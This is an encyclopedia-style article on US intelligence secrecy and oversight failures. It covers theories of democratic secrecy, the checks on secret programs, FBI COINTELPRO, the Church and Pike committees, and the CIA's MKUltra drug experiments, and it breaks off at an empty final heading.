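# Secret programs and the history of US intelligence oversight failures

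## Secret programs and the people meant to watch them

A secret program is a government activity whose existence, methods or legal basis the executive branch has classified, restricting that information to people with a security clearance and a need to know. Much ordinary intelligence work takes this form. But since the Second World War, US intelligence agencies have also run secret programs that broke the law, and have misled the judges and legislators who were supposed to oversee them. The best-known early cases are COINTELPRO, the FBI's campaign to disrupt domestic political groups, and MKUltra, the CIA's experiments with drugs and other means of controlling behavior, some on people who had not consented. The main recent cases are the surveillance programs begun after the September 11, 2001 attacks.

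### The agencies and their work

The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) collects intelligence abroad, largely from human sources, and analyzes it for the president. It also carries out most covert action. Its founding statute denies it police powers and any role in internal security. That work belongs to the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), a part of the Justice Department that enforces federal criminal law and pursues foreign spies and terrorists inside the country. The FBI therefore both makes arrests and gathers intelligence on people it may never charge. The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's own.

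The Director of National Intelligence, an office Congress created in 2004, sits above these agencies. The director coordinates them and shapes their budget but does not run their daily operations. The Senate confirmed the current director, Jay Clayton, on a party-line vote in July 2026 to lead an office "hit by job cuts and surveillance debates", according to Roll Call's *Jay Clayton confirmed as director of national intelligence* (2026).

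The agencies' secret work falls mostly under espionage, surveillance and covert action. Espionage means acquiring information secretly, typically from a person who has access to it and agrees to betray it. Surveillance means monitoring people's communications, movements or records, and it can cover millions of people at once without their noticing. Covert action, as Congress defined it in law in 1991, is activity to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad where the government intends to hide its own role. Planners of such operations have relied on "plausible deniability", a doctrine that *Deep Secrecy* (Pozen, 2010) describes, in which they arrange matters so that the United States can credibly deny its part if an operation comes to light. These differences matter for oversight because a coup is visible whoever arranged it, while the target of a wiretap usually doesn't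 know there is anything to complain about.

Oversight is review of an agency's conduct by a body outside its chain of command or by a legally independent inspector inside the agency. Oversight should make a program accountable, which means that someone outside the program can learn what it does, judge it, and have it changed or stopped. An agency can be subject to a lot of oversight without being accountable, for instance if it briefs legislators who have no means of objecting.

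Some scholars use the words more broadly. Lester's *When Should State Secrets Stay Secret?*, reviewed in the CIA's journal, counts review by intelligence officers and the White House as "internal" accountability, alongside "external" accountability from Congress and the courts. The narrower usage is safer for judging secret programs. J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, approved COINTELPRO, and Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, approved MKUltra, so a check that ended with the head of the agency would have allowed both programs.

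### Why secrecy is hard to square with democracy

Citizens need to know about a policy to judge it, but some policies fail if they are made public. The political theorist Dennis Thompson described this dilemma in a 1999 article, "Democratic Secrecy". Mokrosinska (2022), in *Necessary but Illegitimate*, gives examples of such policies. Police could not infiltrate a criminal network if they announced where they were placing undercover agents, and an army that published its troop positions would make them easier to attack. Secrecy may also improve deliberation, since several studies of legislatures and councils have found that negotiators compromise more readily in private.

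Secrecy keeps people from holding officials to account for conduct they do not know about, and from consenting to it or dissenting from it. It also cuts off debate when a democracy most needs it, which is when citizens disagree about how serious a danger is and what they would give up to reduce it. Mokrosinska's example is the NSA surveillance that Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed in 2013. Reasonable people differ on the program's assumptions about the level of risk and how much privacy was worth trading for security, but the public had no chance to argue about them until the leak.

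Officials often answer that the secrecy was necessary. Mokrosinska accepts that it sometimes is, but denies that this makes it legitimate. The appeal to necessity descends from "reason of state", a tradition that scholars trace to Machiavelli, in which the survival of the state overrides law and morality. A democratic government draws its authority from law and moral principles, so a need to set them aside cannot give it authority. An official who breaks the rules in an emergency might turn out to have been justified, but the act was still unauthorized. In practice, the range of things that governments call national security also keeps growing. A British statute of 1989, for example, gives the domestic security service the task of safeguarding the nation's economic well-being. And the people who say a secret is necessary are usually the only ones who can know whether it is.

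### Three proposed ways out

Thompson's solution was that citizens need not know every secret, as long as they know and can debate the rules under which officials keep secrets. Thompson called this second-order publicity about first-order secrecy. The American classification system partly meets this test, because presidents set its rules in a published executive order, and anyone can object to those rules without seeing classified material.

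How much public rules on secrecy help depends on what they lead people to expect. Pozen builds on a distinction that the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele introduced in 1988. A secret is shallow if ordinary citizens know that the government is withholding something and can roughly guess what. It is deep if a small group of similar officials conceals its very existence, so that nobody else can ask about it. Americans expect their government to use undercover agents against foreign terrorists and to classify the agents' names, so a public rule on classification covers such secrets well enough. During the Second World War, however, the government also conducted radiation experiments on human subjects. Everyone knew that the country was at war and that the military had secrets, but that gave them no real warning of such experiments. Officials can therefore use a rule that citizens have approved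 in general terms to hide conduct that citizens would never have approved, or believed they had forbidden.

Mokrosinska's earlier article, *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* (2018), draws a similar boundary from the theory of political authority. Democratic decisions bind people because of where they come from, whether or not each citizen has examined and liked their content. Citizens can therefore authorize a policy without knowing its details, even when the government withholds them on purpose, as long as the policy stays within limits that citizens have set and someone can check that it does. The argument covers only shallow secrets, because an instruction not to look into something cannot bind people who have never heard of the instruction.

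Sagar (2013), in *Secrets and Leaks*, is pessimistic about who can oversee secret programs. Judges are badly placed to estimate what harm a disclosure would do. Congress relies on the executive branch for its information, and members who receive a secret briefing cannot lawfully publish what they heard or open a public investigation into it unless the matter comes out some other way. Leakers and journalists are better at finding questionable programs, and their disclosures push the courts and Congress into action. A review in the magazine Inside Story adds, from Sagar's argument, that leakers escape "regulatory capture", the tendency of regulators to side with those they regulate. But leakers and journalists are unelected and answer to nobody, and they act on their own sense of right and wrong, sometimes for partisan or personal ends.

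Reviewing *Secrets and Leaks* for the CIA's journal in 2014, Manosevitz defended Sagar against the complaint that the book offers few remedies, arguing that most proposed refinements make oversight worse or merely add layers to it. That may give up too soon, because overseers can be more or less dependent on others for information. The Senate investigators of 1975 and 1976 went through 110,000 documents and had access that no outsiders had been given before, according to the U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Senate Select Committee to Study Governmental Operations with Respect to Intelligence Activities*. They knew far more than a legislator who hears a briefing. Sagar could fairly reply that they began work only after a newspaper had reported illegal spying by the CIA, and that the president had promised to cooperate.

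Michael Colaresi, a political scientist, is more hopeful. His idea is to let leaders keep secrets now on the understanding that the public will see the files later. Voters who know that incompetence or corruption will eventually come out have more reason to trust a government they cannot yet inspect. In *A Boom with Review*, Colaresi (2012) assembled a dataset of the institutions that make later discovery likely: freedom-of-information laws that cover national security, legislative powers of investigation, and a free press. He applied a Bradley-Terry model, which estimates the strength of contestants from their wins and losses against each other, to international disputes. Democracies with these institutions were more likely to win than democracies without them, and inflicted more casualties on their enemies.

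If the finding holds, it undercuts the claim that oversight necessarily weakens security, but some of the reasoning behind it still lacks support. Colaresi's theory depends on democracies with strong retrospective oversight conducting their foreign policy more secretly than others do. The research note *Democracy, Transparency, and Secrecy in Crisis* points out that nobody had yet shown this. Helga Hernes, a former head of Norway's parliamentary oversight committee, objected in a review of Colaresi's later book that such committees mostly examine surveillance of a state's own citizens and rarely touch foreign policy. If so, it is unclear how their work would help a country win disputes abroad. Countries with strong oversight may also differ in other ways that help them win.

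Success in disputes is different from lawful conduct. Delayed disclosure lets citizens identify wrongdoing and those responsible, but as Mokrosinska observes in *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy*, it leaves little chance to put anything right. Oversight committees can act while a program is still running, but they meet in private, where members of the governing party may prefer not to investigate closely, and they work from whatever the agencies agree to hand over. One partial remedy is to give the opposition a real share of control, as in Germany, where majority and minority parties take turns chairing the oversight body.

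### The checks on a program, and how to judge them

The United States relies on many checks at once, none of them strong. Just Security's *The Double Black Box* names Congress, the courts, executive-branch lawyers, inspectors general and whistleblowers as the traditional ones, and notes that thin staffing and limited expertise hold back Congress while the courts largely defer to the executive. A program meets its checks in roughly this order, though not every program meets them all:

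1. Officials decide whether to classify the program, and how few people may know of it.
2. For much national-security surveillance inside the country, the government needs approval from the FISA court, which sits in secret and normally hears only the government's side.
3. The executive branch informs Congress, usually through the intelligence committees of the Senate and the House.
4. People who believe that the program has harmed them can sue.
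5. An inspector general, who works inside the agency but reports to Congress as well as to the agency's head, can investigate.
6. Where private companies do part of the work, the agency has to supervise its contractors.
7. If the official channels fail, a leaker, a journalist or an outside investigator may expose the program.
8. Someone may test whether the program achieves what its defenders claim.

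A check on a secret program can exist in law and still have little effect. To judge whether it works, it helps to ask who learns of the program, how soon, from whom, and what power they have to change it.

Pozen measures the depth of a secret by how many people know it, who they are, how much they know, and when they find out. He imagines a CIA plot to kill a foreign prime minister, known only to the agency's leaders and a few people in the White House. Telling another dozen CIA officers would change little, since they share the same training and habits of discretion. Telling a handful of Justice Department lawyers might end the plot, because their first duty is to enforce the law and assassination is illegal. Timing matters as much as who is told, since disclosure the day after the killing would come too late for anyone to influence the decision.

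The source of a committee's information matters for the reason Sagar gives in his objection to Congress. A committee that knows only what an agency has told it will struggle to discover that the agency has lied. Power matters because of how accountability is defined. A legislator who has heard everything, in good time and from an independent source, still cannot hold a program to account without some way to cut its funding, change the law, or force disclosure.

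### Timeline

- **1947:** Congress passes the National Security Act, which creates the CIA.
- **1975–76:** The Church Committee, a Senate inquiry, investigates abuses by the CIA, the FBI, the NSA and the tax authorities. In May 1976 the Senate sets up a permanent intelligence committee, and the House follows in 1977.
- **1978:** President Jimmy Carter signs the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which creates the FISA court and requires warrants from it for national-security wiretaps inside the United States.
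- **2001:** After the September 11 attacks Congress passes the Patriot Act, which widens surveillance powers. President George W. Bush secretly authorizes the NSA to intercept some communications of people in the United States without court orders.
- **2013:** Edward Snowden gives journalists classified NSA documents, which reveal among other things that the agency has been collecting Americans' phone records in bulk.
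- **2026:** Section 702, the 2008 addition to FISA that lets the agencies obtain foreigners' communications from US companies without individual warrants, lapses on June 12. Collection goes on regardless under a one-year certification that the FISA court approved in March, as *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) explains. In November the heads of the intelligence agencies ask Congress to restore the law, while advocacy groups want any renewal to require a warrant before officials search the collected material for Americans' communications.

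## COINTELPRO and the Church Committee

COINTELPRO, short for "counterintelligence program", was a set of five FBI programs that ran between 1956 and 1971. Counterintelligence ordinarily means protecting an agency's secrets and thwarting foreign spies, but many of COINTELPRO's targets were Americans with no connection to a foreign power. Besides watching them, agents tried to split organizations, get people fired and break up marriages. The fullest account is the Church Committee's *COINTELPRO* (1976), a staff report from the Senate investigation that Frank Church, an Idaho Democrat, led in 1975 and 1976. The committee's staff reviewed more than 20,000 pages of FBI documents and questioned many of the agents under oath.

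### The five programs

The FBI began COINTELPRO in August 1956 with the Communist Party as its first target. It had some reason to, since it held evidence that the party had taken part in Soviet espionage until the late 1940s. Agents later testified that they had no other means because the Supreme Court had made it impossible to prosecute party members under the Smith Act, a 1940 law against advocating the violent overthrow of the government. But the committee's staff noted that the Smith Act rulings came in 1957, after the program had begun.

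| Program | Years | Targets |
|---|---|---|
| Communist Party USA | 1956–71 | Party members at first; from 1960 also civil rights leaders and others whom the FBI thought communists might influence |
| Socialist Workers Party | 1961–69 | A small Trotskyist party that ran candidates for office and, as the FBI conceded, had never engaged in organized violence |
| "White Hate" | 1964–71 | Seventeen Ku Klux Klan organizations and nine other groups, including the American Nazi Party |
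| "Black Nationalist" | 1967–71 | The Nation of Islam and later the Black Panther Party, but also Martin Luther King Jr.'s nonviolent Southern Christian Leadership Conference |
| "New Left" | 1968–71 | Antiwar and student groups, under a label that nobody at the FBI could define |

The Communist Party program accounted for more than half of all the actions headquarters approved, while the Socialist Workers Party program accounted for only 45 actions. Of the 295 actions approved under the Black Nationalist label, 233 were against the Panthers. George Moore, who headed the section responsible, could not satisfactorily explain why King's organization was on the list. He testified that it was "something the section inherited".

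The Klan program gives the FBI's defenders their best case. Klansmen were murdering civil rights workers, and local police often refused to act. Agents had good informants inside the Klan and mostly targeted the same groups they had started with. Bureau witnesses thought the program had worked. None of them thought the New Left program had worked, in part because its targeting was so imprecise.

### How headquarters approved an action

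FBI headquarters forbade field offices to take any COINTELPRO action without its specific approval. A field office sent a written proposal to the supervisor of the relevant program in Washington, who added a recommendation and passed it up. Approval normally had to come from the assistant director in charge of domestic intelligence or someone above him, and often the decision went to one of the bureau's top three officials, who included Hoover. The field office then carried out the plan, using store-bought stationery for any anonymous letters, and reported on results about every ninety days.

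Field offices proposed 3,247 actions and headquarters approved 2,370 of them, or 73 percent. The field offices reported a result in only 527 cases, even though headquarters had told them to give their own work the benefit of any doubt.

Supervisors weighed the harm an action might do against the benefit to the bureau. When considering an anonymous letter accusing someone of adultery, for instance, the New Left supervisor wanted to know how a separation would disrupt the movement. Hardly anyone asked whether an action was legal. When investigators asked whether anybody had ever discussed the programs' constitutionality, Moore answered, "No, we never gave it a thought." The bureau's inspectors checked that offices were pursuing COINTELPRO energetically enough, and their former head testified that judging its propriety was not part of the job. The several layers of review all served to make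 the program more effective and keep it hidden.

About 28 percent of COINTELPRO actions set members of a group, or whole groups, against each other, and a similar share spread propaganda through anonymous mailings and friendly journalists. Roughly 18 percent tried directly to stop people from speaking, teaching, publishing or meeting. Another 9 percent used other parts of government. In one case, the FBI arranged a tax audit of an activist professor, timed to interfere with preparations for protests at the 1968 Democratic convention.

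Some COINTELPRO operations were petty. The FBI's Chicago office filled in 217 housing forms with invented names and addresses, which sent convention demonstrators looking for homes that did not exist. Other operations could have killed people. Agents falsely labeled group members as police informers, a technique known as a "snitch jacket", even in groups known to have murdered informers. In February 1971 headquarters rejected one such proposal against an imprisoned Panther because it might cause his death, but it approved two similar proposals a month later.

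### The letter to Martin Luther King

The FBI opened a security investigation of King's organization in 1962 because it suspected that King was taking advice from two communists, according to the House report on his assassination (National Archives, *JFK Assassination Records*). Attorney General Robert Kennedy approved wiretaps on King in October 1963, but he did not approve the hidden microphones that agents began installing the following January.

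After King's "I have a dream" speech in August 1963, the FBI's intelligence division described him as the country's "most dangerous and effective Negro leader". Officials went beyond gathering information and resolved to destroy King's influence and promote a replacement of their own choosing, as the Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) documents.

On November 21, 1964, the FBI mailed King a tape made from microphones in his hotel rooms, together with an unsigned letter. Its author, a senior FBI official posing as a Black American, called King a fraud and said his end was approaching. David Garrow's *The FBI and Martin Luther King, Jr.* quotes the letter's central threat, "there is only one thing left for you to do". The letter gave King thirty-four days, until Christmas Day, to do it. King and his advisers took this to mean that he should kill himself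 or see the tape released. One agent testified that the tape was meant to destroy King's marriage, and he may have been telling the truth, since the letter never names the act it demands. Under either reading, the FBI was using its surveillance to blackmail a man it had not charged with any crime. In 1977 a federal judge ordered the FBI's King recordings sealed until 2027.

The count of 2,370 COINTELPRO actions probably omits this one, because the FBI filed much of what it did to King under "investigation". The Church Committee remarked that some of it could not be called investigative by any stretch of language. Anyone relying on the COINTELPRO files alone would have missed it.

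### The letter to the Blackstone Rangers

In January 1969 the FBI's Chicago office proposed sending an anonymous letter to the leader of the Blackstone Rangers, a street gang. The letter warned him that the Black Panthers blamed him for getting in their way and that "there's supposed to be a hit out for you". The office described the gang's members as people "to whom violent type activity, shooting, and the like, are second nature". It hoped the gang would retaliate, disrupting the Panthers or bringing reprisals on Panther leaders. Headquarters approved the letter on January 30.

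The FBI said the purpose of COINTELPRO was to prevent violence, but in these cases it was trying to provoke it. Field offices claimed that their actions had led to at least four assaults, three in San Diego and one in New Haven. Two of the victims were women. Moore testified that, as far as he knew, no snitch jacket (the false labeling of a target as an informant) had led to violence. Asked whether that was luck or planning, he said, "Oh, it just happened that way, I am sure."

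### What the other agencies were doing

COINTELPRO was one of many domestic programs that the Senate uncovered. Between 1953 and 1973, the CIA opened and photographed nearly a quarter of a million first-class letters inside the United States, mostly in New York under a project code-named HTLINGUAL. It used them to build a computer index of nearly 1.5 million names. One of the letters was addressed to Richard Nixon, then a candidate for president. The FBI opened at least 130,000 more letters in its own programs. The Church Committee identified twelve mail-opening programs across the two agencies, all of which violated federal law.

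Under SHAMROCK, three telegraph companies secretly gave the NSA millions of private telegrams sent to, from or through the United States. The arrangement began in 1947, five years before the NSA existed, and lasted until May 1975, after the Senate inquiry had begun.

The CIA ran Operation CHAOS from 1967 to 1973 to look for foreign influence on American protest movements. It indexed some 300,000 people and opened files on about 7,200 Americans and more than 100 domestic groups, although its founding statute barred it from internal-security work. The Army also kept intelligence files on an estimated 100,000 Americans. Its agents once attended a Halloween party for schoolchildren in Washington because they thought a local dissident might be there.

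These totals cannot be added together because they count different things (letters, names, telegrams and files), and the same person could appear in all of them. But they show that the problem extended well beyond Hoover's FBI.

### How the Senate investigated

A 1971 burglary of an FBI office and press reports in 1974 exposed parts of this activity, and in January 1975 the Senate voted 82 to 4 to create a select committee. The committee had six Democrats and five Republicans, the power to subpoena witnesses and documents, and a list of fourteen matters to examine. At its peak it employed 150 staff. It held 126 full committee meetings and examined about 800 witnesses, some 250 of them under oath in closed sessions and 50 in public. The U.S. Senate Historical Office credits it with reading 110,000 documents, but the committee's own count was 110,000 pages.

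The committee was slow to obtain documents. Under what officials called the "third agency rule", every agency mentioned in a document had to review it before it could be handed over. The FBI removed informants' names. The head of its COINTELPRO unit refused to describe one operation that had supposedly caused a steep fall in Communist Party membership, saying it involved foreign counterintelligence. When senators asked whether similar actions had taken place after COINTELPRO officially ended in April 1971, the bureau first said it had found none. It later disclosed two, and the committee discovered a third.

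Even so, the Church Committee described the agencies' cooperation as generally good. It concluded that oversight cannot work without regular access to an agency's working documents, because briefings by senior officials "do not adequately describe the realities".

In 1974, before the Church Committee's investigation, a Justice Department committee under Assistant Attorney General Henry Petersen reviewed COINTELPRO. Petersen's lawyers worked from FBI summaries that omitted the targets' names and affiliations, and could check only a sample against the files. They found some practices abhorrent, but judged the interference with free speech "insubstantial" and advised against a criminal investigation. Senate staff who had read the files called the same program a "sophisticated vigilante operation". Access to the files may not fully explain the difference, since the Justice Department was judging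 its own bureau and also had to defend it in court. The Senate staff also relied on the summaries to calculate the percentages for each technique.

The House ran a parallel inquiry under Otis Pike, a New York Democrat, which paid more attention to what intelligence cost and how well it worked. Church negotiated over access and what to publish, while Pike fought the White House on both. Pike's committee voted to hold Secretary of State Henry Kissinger in contempt for withholding documents. In January 1976 the full House voted 246 to 124 not to release Pike's report until the president had cleared it. A leaked copy appeared in the Village Voice weeks later, and attention shifted to who had leaked it. Pike asked some questions that Church largely left alone, so the two inquiries do not simply show that cooperation works and confrontation fails. But the Senate committee got its findings officially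 published, and they became the basis for legislation.

### What presidents and attorneys general knew

The Church Committee's final report found abuses under every administration from Franklin Roosevelt's to Nixon's and blamed a failure to apply constitutional checks and balances to intelligence work. Pike's committee likewise concluded that the CIA had generally done what presidents wanted. These findings differed from Church's suggestion in the summer of 1975 that the CIA might have been behaving like a rogue elephant. If that had been true of the CIA and the other agencies, the remedy would have been to control the agencies, not their supervisors.

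The FBI gave the Senate every document it could find to show that it had told its superiors about COINTELPRO. In May 1958 Hoover wrote to Attorney General William Rogers and to an aide of President Eisenhower that the bureau had a program to promote disruption within the Communist Party, using informants and anonymous mailings. A briefing paper for a meeting of Eisenhower's cabinet that November contained much the same information. Hoover informed Robert Kennedy, in vaguer terms, in January 1961. In 1965 he wrote to Attorney General Nicholas Katzenbach that the FBI was "seizing every opportunity to disrupt" the Klan, and Katzenbach replied by praising the bureau's penetration of Klan groups. Hoover also took papers describing the programs to secret sessions of a House appropriations subcommittee in several years, though no transcript survives to show what he told its members.

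Hoover never told these officials about the techniques most likely to hurt people, such as letters to spouses or snitch jackets. The FBI also could not show that it had told anyone outside the bureau about the Socialist Workers Party, Black Nationalist or New Left programs. There is no sign that the officials who did receive a letter or briefing asked for more information, and the bureau took their silence as permission.

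Ramsey Clark, attorney general from 1967 to 1969, received a ten-page memorandum that included a sentence about "provoking scandal" in the Florida Klan. He testified that he had either not read it or not read it carefully. Katzenbach argued that Hoover had no reason to seek approval from attorneys general who would have refused it. His argument is persuasive about the worst methods but less so about the programs themselves, since anyone who read that the FBI was disrupting a political party could have asked how it was doing so.

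Presidents also had a reason not to look too closely at the agencies, which they found useful. Roosevelt had the FBI file the names of people who sent telegrams opposing his defense policy. Lyndon Johnson asked it to check the records of his critics and of staff working for Barry Goldwater, his opponent in 1964. Most administrations got political gossip from the FBI's wiretaps.

The CIA's mail openings better fit the view that intelligence agencies acted outside presidential control. In a 1970 report to Nixon, the heads of the CIA and the FBI correctly called mail opening illegal, falsely said it had stopped, and proposed starting it again. Nixon approved the plan even though they had told him mail opening was illegal, then withdrew his approval five days later. The CIA opened letters throughout this period and continued after he withdrew his approval.

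On this evidence, senior officials gave the agencies broad goals, pressed for results and preferred not to hear about methods. The agencies used that freedom and hid what they expected their superiors to reject. They were therefore neither out of control nor simply following orders. An overseer who only waits for an agency to volunteer the facts will fail whether senior officials avoid hearing about its methods or the agency hides them.

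### The dissenters

John Tower of Texas, the committee's vice chairman, and Goldwater, another member, refused to sign the final report. Tower did not deny the abuses and, in a separate statement, accepted that all three branches needed a larger role in supervising intelligence, but he warned Congress not to unnecessarily restrain the president's discretion in national security. Goldwater feared that publishing so much would damage American foreign policy. Other members who added their own views included Howard Baker, also a Republican, and the Democrats Philip Hart and Robert Morgan.

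Critics outside the committee thought that Church was using the inquiry to run for president, and he did declare his candidacy in March 1976. Opponents made their harshest charge after Richard Welch, the CIA's station chief in Athens, was murdered in December 1975, when they blamed the climate of disclosure for his death. The committee had not published Welch's name, but a magazine and an Athens newspaper had already printed it.

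Tower's warning carries more weight for foreign operations, where a president may have to act fast and in secret, than for COINTELPRO. National security did not require the FBI to pursue a student for carrying a sign with an obscene word on it. Clarence Kelley, the bureau's director from 1973, defended it by telling the Senate that agents had done what they felt the president, Congress and the public expected of them. That is partly true, since the FBI was under pressure to stop the riots and bombings of the time, but most of the public did not know what the bureau was doing.

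### What changed, and what did not

The committee made 96 recommendations in its domestic report. The reforms that came out of the inquiry between 1976 and 1978 were substantial:

- The Senate and then the House set up permanent intelligence committees. Goldwater, despite his objections to the inquiry, had become vice chairman of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence (1979) within three years of its creation.
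- Attorney General Edward Levi issued guidelines for the FBI in 1976. Agents now needed specific facts pointing to violence and a federal crime before they could open a full investigation of a domestic group. Levi's department had considered letting the attorney general authorize "preventive action" against potentially violent groups, and dropped the idea.
- President Gerald Ford issued an executive order in February 1976 that banned political assassination and set up a board to review the legality of intelligence work. President Jimmy Carter replaced it with a broader order in 1978.
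- Congress passed FISA, with its warrant requirement, in 1978.

Levi also set up a program to notify people whom COINTELPRO had harmed.

The Church Committee most wanted basic laws, or charters, stating what each agency could and could not do. The NSA and the FBI's domestic intelligence work had none, and the committee considered the CIA's vague and incomplete. Senators introduced a charter for the intelligence agencies in 1978 and one for the FBI in 1979, but Congress passed neither. The committee also asked Congress to repeal or amend the Smith Act, modernize the espionage law and give victims of illegal intelligence work broader rights to sue. The Smith Act's ban on advocating the overthrow of the government is still law, as is the core of the 1917 Espionage Act. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 gave victims a right to sue over illegal electronic surveillance, but this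 was narrower than what the committee had proposed.

Without charters, many of the new limits depended on orders that a later administration could rewrite without asking Congress. President Ronald Reagan replaced Carter's order with his own in 1981. Attorneys general loosened Levi's guidelines in 1983 and again after the September 11 attacks.

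## MKUltra and experiments on people

The CIA destroyed most of its files on MKUltra, its research into controlling human behavior, two years before the Church Committee began work. The committee had fuller records of COINTELPRO, whose actions it could count because the FBI had kept the paperwork. Investigators still learned a good deal about MKUltra, mostly from one internal inspection report and seven boxes of misfiled financial records.

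### How the program worked

Allen Dulles authorized MKUltra in April 1953, soon after he became the CIA's director. The agency had already tried drugs and hypnosis in interrogations under two earlier projects, BLUEBIRD and ARTICHOKE, and its officials feared that hostile governments would use such methods on Americans. Dulles assigned the work to the agency's technical staff, where the chemist Sidney Gottlieb ran it.

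Dulles also waived the usual controls. According to the CIA's *Report of Inspection of MKULTRA* (1963), the technical staff alone controlled the program's records and accounts and could draw money by signing a simple certificate. Dulles at first exempted the program from audit, though the agency began limited audits within a year. MKUltra eventually took a fifth of the technical staff's research budget.

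The CIA paid out much of the money as grants through foundations that hid its role. The National Security Archive (2024), a research group that publishes declassified records, describes two. A Georgetown University pathologist ran the Geschickter Fund for Medical Research, and a Cornell neurologist ran the Human Ecology Society. A scientist could take a grant, publish the results without mentioning their intelligence uses, and account for the spending in the normal way, while the university knew nothing of the CIA's involvement. The inspector general wrote in 1963 that the key researchers had security clearances and knew who was paying. Stansfield Turner, the CIA's director in 1977, told the Senate that most of the people and institutions involved had not known.

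Researchers first looked for promising substances and tried them on animals. Doctors in hospitals and prisons then tested them on people. The inspector general described these subjects as volunteers "where health permits". In the last stage, the CIA gave drugs to people who did not know they were in an experiment.

### Drugging people without their knowledge

Gottlieb's staff believed that volunteers under a doctor's care would not react as a real target would. In 1955 they made an informal arrangement with agents of the Federal Bureau of Narcotics on the West Coast, and in 1961 they added a second one on the East Coast. The agents met people in bars and elsewhere, invited some of them to apartments that the CIA paid for, and slipped them LSD or other drugs. Some of these people were informers or suspected criminals, whom an agent could approach as part of his job, but the inspector general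 recorded tests on people "at all social levels, high and low".

The tests had little scientific value because the narcotics agents were not trained observers and seldom saw a subject after the first few hours. Several people fell ill for hours or days, and at least one went to the hospital, but the agent could only make discreet inquiries afterwards. Before each test, CIA officers considered the chance that a doctor who knew nothing of the program would diagnose the illness correctly, which they saw as a danger to the program.

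The best-known victim was Frank Olson, a civilian scientist who worked on biological weapons for the Army. In November 1953, Gottlieb and his colleagues put LSD in Olson's drink at a work retreat in Maryland. A little over a week later, Olson fell to his death from a New York hotel room he was sharing with Gottlieb's deputy. His family did not learn about the LSD until 1975.

The CIA did not tell the Army's drug testers about the death either. As a result, according to a Church Committee chapter reproduced by the Schaffer Online Library of Drug Policy, the Army went ahead with LSD field tests partly because it believed the drug had never had lasting effects on anyone.

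### The inspector general's warning

The CIA's inspector general inspected the technical staff in 1957, and a later CIA memorandum, *Kennedy Committee Interest in IG Surveys of OTS*, confirms that the report mentioned the drug research. The drugging continued. A second inspection in 1963 went much further. The inspector general considered the subject so sensitive that he had only one copy of the report typed, for the director.

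He found that only two people on the technical staff fully understood the program and that they had written down little of what they knew. Some files held almost nothing. For the tests on unsuspecting people, the practice was "to maintain no records of the planning and approval". The inspectors could not do a normal review because they had no list of the substances the program had developed and no consistent account of what each project had cost or achieved. The technical staff said that responsibility for the covert tests passed to the Bureau of Narcotics, but predicted that its chief would deny knowing about them.

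The inspector general acknowledged that the tests jeopardized the rights of US citizens and that parts of the program might be illegal. But when he recommended ending the tests on unwitting Americans, the reason he gave was the damage to the CIA if anyone found out. He noted that some testing on foreigners was already going on, and suggested that undercover agents abroad were better placed to do it than narcotics agents at home. He also wanted MKUltra to continue under a new charter with proper records.

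His report led the CIA to stop the tests on unwitting Americans and close MKUltra in 1964, although Richard Helms, who then headed clandestine operations, argued for resuming the tests. Some of the research continued under the name MKSEARCH. Nobody informed the people who had been drugged. The inspector answered only to the director and, unlike his successors, had no duty to tell Congress.

### Seven boxes

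In January 1973, shortly before retiring, Gottlieb destroyed the MKUltra files with the approval of Helms, who had become director. When Senate investigators asked about the program in 1975, the CIA gave them the 1963 report and some payment records, and former officials said they could not remember the details.

John Marks, a former State Department official, had asked for documents under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. In March 1977 Frank Laubinger, the CIA employee handling such requests, searched even the places that should have held nothing relevant. He found seven boxes that a budget office had sent to a records center in 1970. Those papers would normally have stayed with the program's own files, which is why Gottlieb missed them in 1973 and the agency missed them again in 1975. Turner learned of the boxes in July and informed the Senate about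 a week later.

The boxes held perhaps 8,000 pages, mostly vouchers, accounts and payment approvals. Turner presented the results at a Senate hearing on August 3, 1977, published as *Project MKULTRA, the CIA's Program of Research in Behavioral Modification* (Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, 1977). The papers covered 149 subprojects and named 185 outside researchers. Turner said the researchers had worked at 80 institutions, but the colleges, companies, hospitals and prisons he listed add up to 74, and Senator Edward Kennedy put the total at 86.

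Turner's staff sorted the subprojects by subject. Of the 56 on drugs or alcohol, they concluded that:

- 6 involved people who did not know they were being tested;
- 14 definitely used volunteers;
- 19 probably used volunteers, but some of these may have included unwitting subjects too;
- 17 probably involved no human testing.

Much of the rest was less sinister, including sleep studies, library searches, and four subprojects on how an officer could use a magician's techniques to slip someone a drug.

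Kennedy said the new records revealed a far larger program than anyone had thought. Turner replied that they mainly added detail. Turner was right about the number of projects, since the inspector general had already counted 144 in 1963. But in 1975 the CIA had told Kennedy's subcommittee about only some thirty institutions, so the new records more than doubled the program's known reach into universities and hospitals.

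The financial papers could not replace the missing reports on what researchers did and found. They contained no names of people drugged without their knowledge. Nobody could work out the purpose of three subprojects, and it was unclear whether inmates in some prison experiments had been given a choice. Turner's staff also found no evidence that any president had known about MKUltra, but Senator Malcolm Wallop thought it naive to take this as proof that none had.

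The CIA secretly gave $375,000 towards a new wing at Georgetown University Hospital, passing it off as a private donation so that the federal government would match it. The agreement reserved a sixth of the space for CIA research. Turner could document the payment, the deception and the planned research, but he had no evidence of what happened in the building afterwards. The CIA's 1957 inspection report had mentioned the gift, and the agency said it had shown the passage to the Church Committee. Senator Richard Schweiker, who had served on that committee, could not tell whether this was true. The CIA had let his staff read parts of the report and take notes, but only at its headquarters.

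Later investigators found more evidence outside the CIA's archives. George White, the narcotics agent who ran the safehouses, left papers that are now at Stanford University. In his diary for June 6, 1952, he noted that Gottlieb had asked him to become a CIA consultant and that he had agreed. According to a CIA memo written after Olson's death, the agency had supplied White with LSD. The drugging therefore probably began before 1955, the date in the inspector general's report. HistoryNet's *Gottlieb Testifies On CIA Drug Program* records that Gottlieb testified to Kennedy's subcommittee in September 1977, in closed session and with immunity from prosecution. Lawyers questioned him again under oath in 1983.

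### Record and legend

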